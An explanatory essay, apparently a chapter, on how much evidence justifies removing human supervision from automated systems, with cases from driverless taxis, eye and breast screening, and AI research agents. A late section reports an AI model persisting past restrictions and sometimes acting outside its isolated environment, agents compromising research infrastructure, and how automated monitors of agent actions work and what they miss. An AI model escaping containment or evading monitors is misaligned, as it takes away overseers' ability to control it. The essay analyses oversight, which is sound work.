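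Asking a model to check its own work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Angelidis and colleagues report that on one set of questions about satellite data, two rounds of self-review raised the share of questions Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered correctly from 40.0% to 64.5%. But its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 72% before and 71% after. In the hospital's terms, coverage rose and selective risk stayed about the same.

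### What happens when the person takes over

Even a perfectly timed referral helps only if the person is ready for it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that is difficult. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave operators with the rest, which tends to be the hardest. Operators then lose practice because the machine does the routine work. They are also poor at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

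A person taking over also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in only when an alarm sounds has no such preparation. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills.

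A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors who use AI can become worse at working without it. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to help find growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

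In a 2013 simulator study, Gold and colleagues warned drivers of an obstacle either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach it. Drivers given 5 seconds reacted faster but generally drove worse. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and their times were longer and more variable when they had been reading. The average takeover time would be a poor basis for a Level 3 car's warning, because the slowest drivers also need enough time. A driver may also have a hand on the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

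A radiologist usually has more time than a driver, but she may trust the system too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. This was a reading test, and radiologists may be more careful when a patient's health depends on them.

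Overreliance could remove much of the benefit of referring films. In the earlier example, the system's drafts are wrong for about 20 of the 100 hard films. If radiologists saw the drafts and corrected only 45% of the wrong ones, 11 errors would remain. The total cost would be 10,250, more than twice the 4,750 the hospital had calculated. The hospital could instead ask radiologists to read referred films before seeing the draft. That would take longer but make their judgement more independent.

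### How many cases people can review

The cost of 10 per referral also depends on a radiologist being free. If each referred film takes three minutes, 100 referrals take five hours, which one person can manage in a day. If an update to the Type B scanners makes the appearance check flag another 400 films, the radiologist has 25 hours of work. Referrals are likely to arrive in bunches like this because one cause can affect hundreds of films.

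The hospital then has to delay films, release some without review or ask radiologists to hurry. The fixed 2% threshold no longer helps, because every film a radiologist reads takes the place of another. Radiologists should start with the films where their review is likely to prevent the most harm, taking into account how long each patient can wait. A film with a 3% risk of error would normally be referred, but it may have to wait behind one with a 20% risk.

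False alarms also use up attention. If three in four referrals turn out to be unnecessary, as in the runway test, a radiologist may start to expect to find nothing wrong and read them less carefully. The National Academies describe a related problem in factories, where human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and each person supervises more robots.

Before approving bounded autonomy, the hospital should measure how many referrals its radiologists can read well on a busy day, as well as how many the system produces on an average day. If referrals went over the radiologists' limit, demoting the task to supervised operation would take even more of their time, so the hospital would need spare staff or an arrangement with another hospital.

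### Reaching a safe state first

Some systems can avoid the deadline by making the situation safe before anyone responds. A Level 4 car does this when it stops by itself. The National Academies describe a milder response for a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It can slow down as it approaches and turn up its headlights at night. This may let it recognise the object. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

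Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, compared two responses to a failure on a drone over a populated area. The default was to open a parachute. The alternative was to search for a safe landing place with the drone's sensors, while monitoring the learned components as they ran, and it appeared to be much safer. A parachute is simpler and doesn't depend on interpreting images correctly, but it can't steer the drone away from a crowd. A drone could use both, opening the parachute only if the checks rejected every landing place.

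Designs like these suit bounded autonomy well because a person can take 25 seconds, or 25 minutes, to respond without making things worse. But they need a safe state that the system can reliably reach, and a system that stops too readily can also cause harm, as when a car halts in a fast lane at every unfamiliar shadow.

Developers can often create a safe state for an AI agent by changing the order of its steps. For example, an agent rebooking a passenger can stop at any point without stranding them if it reserves the new seat before cancelling the old one. Developers can also require approval just before the first irreversible action, so that the agent does the reversible work and then waits.

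The hospital's X-ray system has a safe state only for routine films, because those can wait for a radiologist. The operating domain therefore has to cover radiologists' availability as well as the type of scanner. If no radiologist can read a referred emergency film in time at three in the morning, emergency films at that hour are outside the domain, even if they come from a Type A scanner.

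## How much evidence justifies removing supervision

Once the hospital has radiologists ready to read the referred films, it still has to decide how many films its X-ray system must read correctly before they stop checking the rest. A system that makes a serious mistake on one film in 34 has a 5% chance of reading 100 films in a row without one. Statisticians have a simple rule for how long the run needs to be, though its assumptions rarely hold exactly. In practice, people have removed supervision from driving and medical systems on quite different amounts of evidence.

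### The rule of three

Suppose the system has the same probability p of failing on every film, and its result on one film has no bearing on the next. The chance that it reads n films without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

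When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 films without a serious mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the system makes one on fewer than 1 film in 1,000. If the hospital finds one mistake, it needs about 4,700 films to show the same thing, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

A good system can easily fail this test. One that makes a serious mistake on 1 film in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of reading 3,000 films without a serious mistake. Even a system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 74% chance. A hospital that wants a good system to pass has to plan a longer trial and allow a few mistakes.

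The hospital also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose the supplier makes a small repair after each mistake and restarts the count, but the true error rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching the required 3,000 films without a mistake, so there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The hospital should therefore count the abandoned attempts too.

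### When 3,000 films are worth less

Films from the same patient are related, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different patients. If the 3,000 films come from 600 patients with five films each, and mistakes on one patient's films have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The hospital then has the equivalent of 1,000 independent films, and the upper bound rises to 0.3%.

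The rule also applies only to the mix of cases in the trial. If 30 of the 3,000 films show a collapsed lung and the system gets them all right, its failure rate on collapsed lungs could still be about 10%. A larger share of these films could then raise the overall failure rate without any change to the system.

The evidence also depends on how reliably reviewers notice failures. If the radiologists who check the films catch only half of the system's mistakes, 3,000 films with no recorded mistake give an upper bound of 0.2% on the error rate, twice what the hospital would calculate if it assumed they caught every mistake.

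Monthly updates would interrupt the count too, since 3,000 films take about eight weeks to accumulate at 20,000 eligible films a year. The hospital can keep some of the earlier evidence by running the old and new versions on the same stored films and asking radiologists to examine every film where the two versions disagree. If there are few disagreements and the new version is right in nearly all of them, much of the old record still applies. But this doesn't test how the new version will handle next month's patients.

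A clean record also supports predictions over only about the same length of time. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a program known only to have run for some time without failing. It has a roughly even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as an understanding of how the program works, which is hard to get for a learned model.

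### How many miles a driverless car needs

Road deaths are so rare that the rule of three requires a very large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

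Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a trial would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. The same fleet would take about 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. At a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury. A company can therefore learn about its cars' injury rate long before their death rate. But a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

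Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by the time it opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Most of those miles were with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who could take over. The safety driver may have prevented crashes that the car would have caused alone, so the crash record from those miles may understate the risk of removing the driver.

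Waymo simulated what would have happened if its safety drivers hadn't taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 collisions and other contacts over about 6.1 million miles, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 were simulated. Counting only the real events would have left out more than half of those relevant to removing the driver, although the simulated ones depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

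The company withdrew its safety drivers one area at a time. In a new city, it usually starts with employees at the wheel, then carries employees without a driver, and later opens the service to the public.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. They used Waymo journeys up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel, and matched the human figures to the places and types of road where Waymo operated.

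Waymo's rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death was 85% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes that caused any reported injury were 96% less frequent (87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less frequent. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types, though some types had too few crashes to tell whether the cars were better or worse.

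In an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo's cars were in 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles of driving, compared with 2.8 per million miles for human drivers.

One objection is that the researchers work for Waymo. The crash reports are public because American regulators require companies to file them, but the mileage comes from Waymo. Another objection is that the researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. They did this because driverless-car companies have to report even minor crashes, while ordinary drivers often don't tell the police. If the police never hear of about a third of injury crashes, a real reduction of 80% would look like about 70% without the adjustment. Airbag crashes are harder to leave unreported, and the reduction in those is also large, so the adjustment can't account for most of the difference between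 Waymo and human drivers.

Choosing which drivers to compare the cars with is harder. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober professional in a new car would be a harder standard. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used insurance claims to make a somewhat stricter comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average insured driver. Compared with drivers of recent models, they had 86% and 90% fewer.

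The evidence on deaths remains thin. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal event in 56.7 million miles, so even a record with no fatal events would only put the upper bound on the system's rate at about five times the human rate. Waymo's running total had passed 127 million miles by September 2025, still less than half of the 275 million miles without a death needed to bring that bound down to the human rate.

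Good averages can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses more than a dozen times, in some cases after the company had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software. No child was hurt, so injury counts don't include these events, but parents would reasonably want to know about them.

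### Who is still watching the taxis

Waymo still employs remote assistants, who respond to requests from its cars or suggest a route while the cars drive themselves. This depends on enough assistants being free. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars sent requests for confirmation at unlit traffic lights at the same time. The requests built up faster than staff could answer them, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Its cars had driven tens of millions of miles safely, but had spent few hours in such conditions.

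Permission to operate without supervision can be withdrawn quickly, as happened to Waymo's competitor Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company withdrew its driverless fleet across the country. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with people at the wheel. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a collision, and few test plans would have included a person trapped under the car.

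### Eye screening without a specialist

Regulators allowed IDx-DR, a medical program, to work without supervision on the evidence of a much smaller trial. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor checking its answer.

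*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten American clinics. Ordinary clinic staff, given a few hours' training, took photographs for the program to read. An independent reading centre judged each patient's eyes from better images, without knowing the program's answer. Of the 900 patients, 819 had complete results.

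| | Patients | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 198 | 173 | 25 |
| No disease or mild disease | 621 | 556 | 65 |

The program found 87% of the patients who needed a specialist and cleared 90% of those who didn't. The researchers had set standards of 85% and 82.5% in advance, and the results exceeded both after a statistical adjustment for how they recruited patients. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the program onto the market for use with one specified camera in adults not previously diagnosed with the disease. Abràmoff had founded the company that makes the program, so there was good reason to use an outside reading centre.

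Missing one in eight cases was acceptable for this program because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients should be screened again a year later, and many of them would otherwise not have been screened at all. Patients with a positive result go to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. An error rate that high would be nowhere near acceptable in a driverless taxi. Removing supervision was justified here because the trial gives a reasonable estimate of how often the program is wrong and most of its mistakes do little harm.

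Later field results varied widely by product and clinic. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven screening programs on 311,604 images from almost 24,000 American veterans. Each program detected between 51% and 86% of the patients with disease. A regulator's approval of one program is therefore weak evidence for another that does the same job.

When Google tried its eye-screening program in clinics in Thailand, Beede and colleagues (2020) found that it rejected 21% of about 1,800 images as too poor to grade, partly because some clinics had no room they could darken. Nurses had to retake the pictures or refer patients who might have been healthy. In a later Thai study of more than 7,600 patients, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the program detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who read the same images. Specialists still reviewed the program's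 results during that study, so it tested the program's accuracy but not the effect of removing their review.

The strongest case for letting a program screen patients without supervision is that many patients referred to a specialist don't go. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate examination by an autonomous program or an ordinary referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% in the second.

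### Mammograms with one reader or two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select the mammograms that needed only one reader. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either the usual double reading or a process in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

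Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the new arrangement than in the old one (61,248 versus 109,692). The radiologists also found more cancers (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women) and recalled almost the same share of healthy women for further tests.

A higher detection rate could be misleading, since some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, while dangerous ones were missed. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted 82 in the new arrangement and 93 in the old, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers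 had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new arrangement passed. It wasn't shown to be better on this measure, because the interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of the cancers, while the usual double reading found 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result.

MASAI is better evidence for removing supervision than the other medical studies here, because the researchers removed some of it at random and tracked the results for two years. But they removed only the second reader. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, with the software's marks to help, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody looked at the lowest-scoring ones. It also tested only one product in one country's programme, where radiologists were used to reading large numbers of mammograms.

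### AI agents that do AI research

AI companies now use AI for a good deal of their research, and they have a different kind of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do, build and test the solution, and put it into use.

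The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% for March, so almost all the rise came in five months. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic rated none of the measured work AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that always rated too high would inflate every month's figure. That alone couldn't produce a rise from 1% to 26%, but a change in the records could. If staff began to mention Claude more often in their messages, or if agents began to write the messages themselves, the index might rise faster than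 the work changed. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

Even a perfect index would measure autonomy, not the quality of the work. A hospital could raise its score by telling its radiologists to stop checking the system's output.

Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and that a separate program screened every action before it took effect. In August, that program blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second program reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two records per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. People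 therefore see roughly one in every one to two million records through this process, though the researchers who gave the agents their tasks also see some of what they do.

In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI says that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This measure is closer to what a manager would need to know. A program classified the tasks, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

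These successes don't show how the agents would do without supervision, just as X-ray reports corrected by a radiologist don't show how accurate the drafts were. Some interventions were probably too minor to change the outcome. But if even half of them were necessary, more than a quarter of these successes would have been failures without supervision.

### A withdrawal and a partial return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also describes taking a permission away. The company first gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a general-purpose model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way to act outside the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour,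 and the company paused access.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To check these changes, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious attempts to bypass the safeguards.

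This is close to the demotion and requalification that the Digital Apprentice rule requires for a single skill. The sequence was sensible because starting with a few monitored users kept the harm small, and the model returned with more supervision than before. The evidence for its return is harder to judge, since replaying known incidents only tests whether the safeguards catch failures like those already seen. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the model ran after its return, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three to the clean weeks. OpenAI also ran the model, built the monitor, judged the severity of the misses and made the decision itself.

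On the day OpenAI published this account, it shut down the service that ran code for training its models because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Its September report describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and kept a significant number paused until it had moved them to more secure environments. A few good weeks with one restored model had provided no evidence about how agents would behave under other conditions.

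The restrictions also moved work to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August, the computing power that Astra-class models received for this kind of training fell by 59%. About 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. That may be safe if those models are less capable, but a company that demotes one system should check what replaces it.

### Outside checks on the laboratories

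METR has twice examined Anthropic's evidence about automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on this subject and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions, and noted that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

In the second examination, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers had much better access and spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration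 to AI. People still controlled the research and AI mainly assisted them, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the most informative evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

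### Why the same amount of evidence isn't enough everywhere

| Setting | Cost of a mistake | Stability of the domain | Number of cases | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Possibly a death, within seconds | Defined areas, but roads and software change | 56.7 million miles, still few for deaths | Mainly company researchers, using crash reports filed with regulators |
| Eye screening | Usually a delay, sometimes lost sight | One approved camera and a slowly changing disease | 819 patients in the pivotal trial | An outside reading centre, in a trial led by the inventor |
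| Breast screening | A late diagnosis of cancer | A national programme and one product | About 106,000 women | Academic researchers, with random assignment |
| AI research agents | From wasted computing to harm outside the company | Models and tasks change within months | Over a billion decisions in one month | Mostly the companies, with some outside review |

The research agents have by far the most cases but arguably the weakest evidence for removing supervision. The rule of three can't turn a single clean month of a billion decisions into an extremely low upper bound on the error rate, because the decisions aren't independent and nobody knows which were right. Thousands of agents running the same model share its weaknesses, and the blocked actions are only those that another program judged to be bad, so any it failed to recognise are missing. The 198 diseased patients in the eye trial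 support a firmer conclusion because a reading centre established the correct answer for each.

A stable domain or a chance to recover can partly make up for the risk that an error will cause serious harm. The taxis have less of both than the screening programmes, so it is especially important to monitor them after the safety driver has gone. Many of the mistakes research agents make are trivial, but a few could be very serious, so a single threshold for all of their work would make little sense.

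Breast screening is the best example for the hospital to follow. The hospital could randomly assign routine normal reports either to go straight to the treating doctor or to be checked first by a radiologist, then follow both groups of patients until later scans or illnesses revealed the mistakes. Suppose radiologists who check the drafts make serious mistakes on 0.5% of films, and the hospital would accept no more than 0.7% without the check. If the two arrangements were equally safe, the hospital would need about 15,000 films in each group for an 80% chance of showing that removing the check raised the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. At 20,000 films a year, the trial would take a year and a half, during which the supplier would have to leave the model unchanged.
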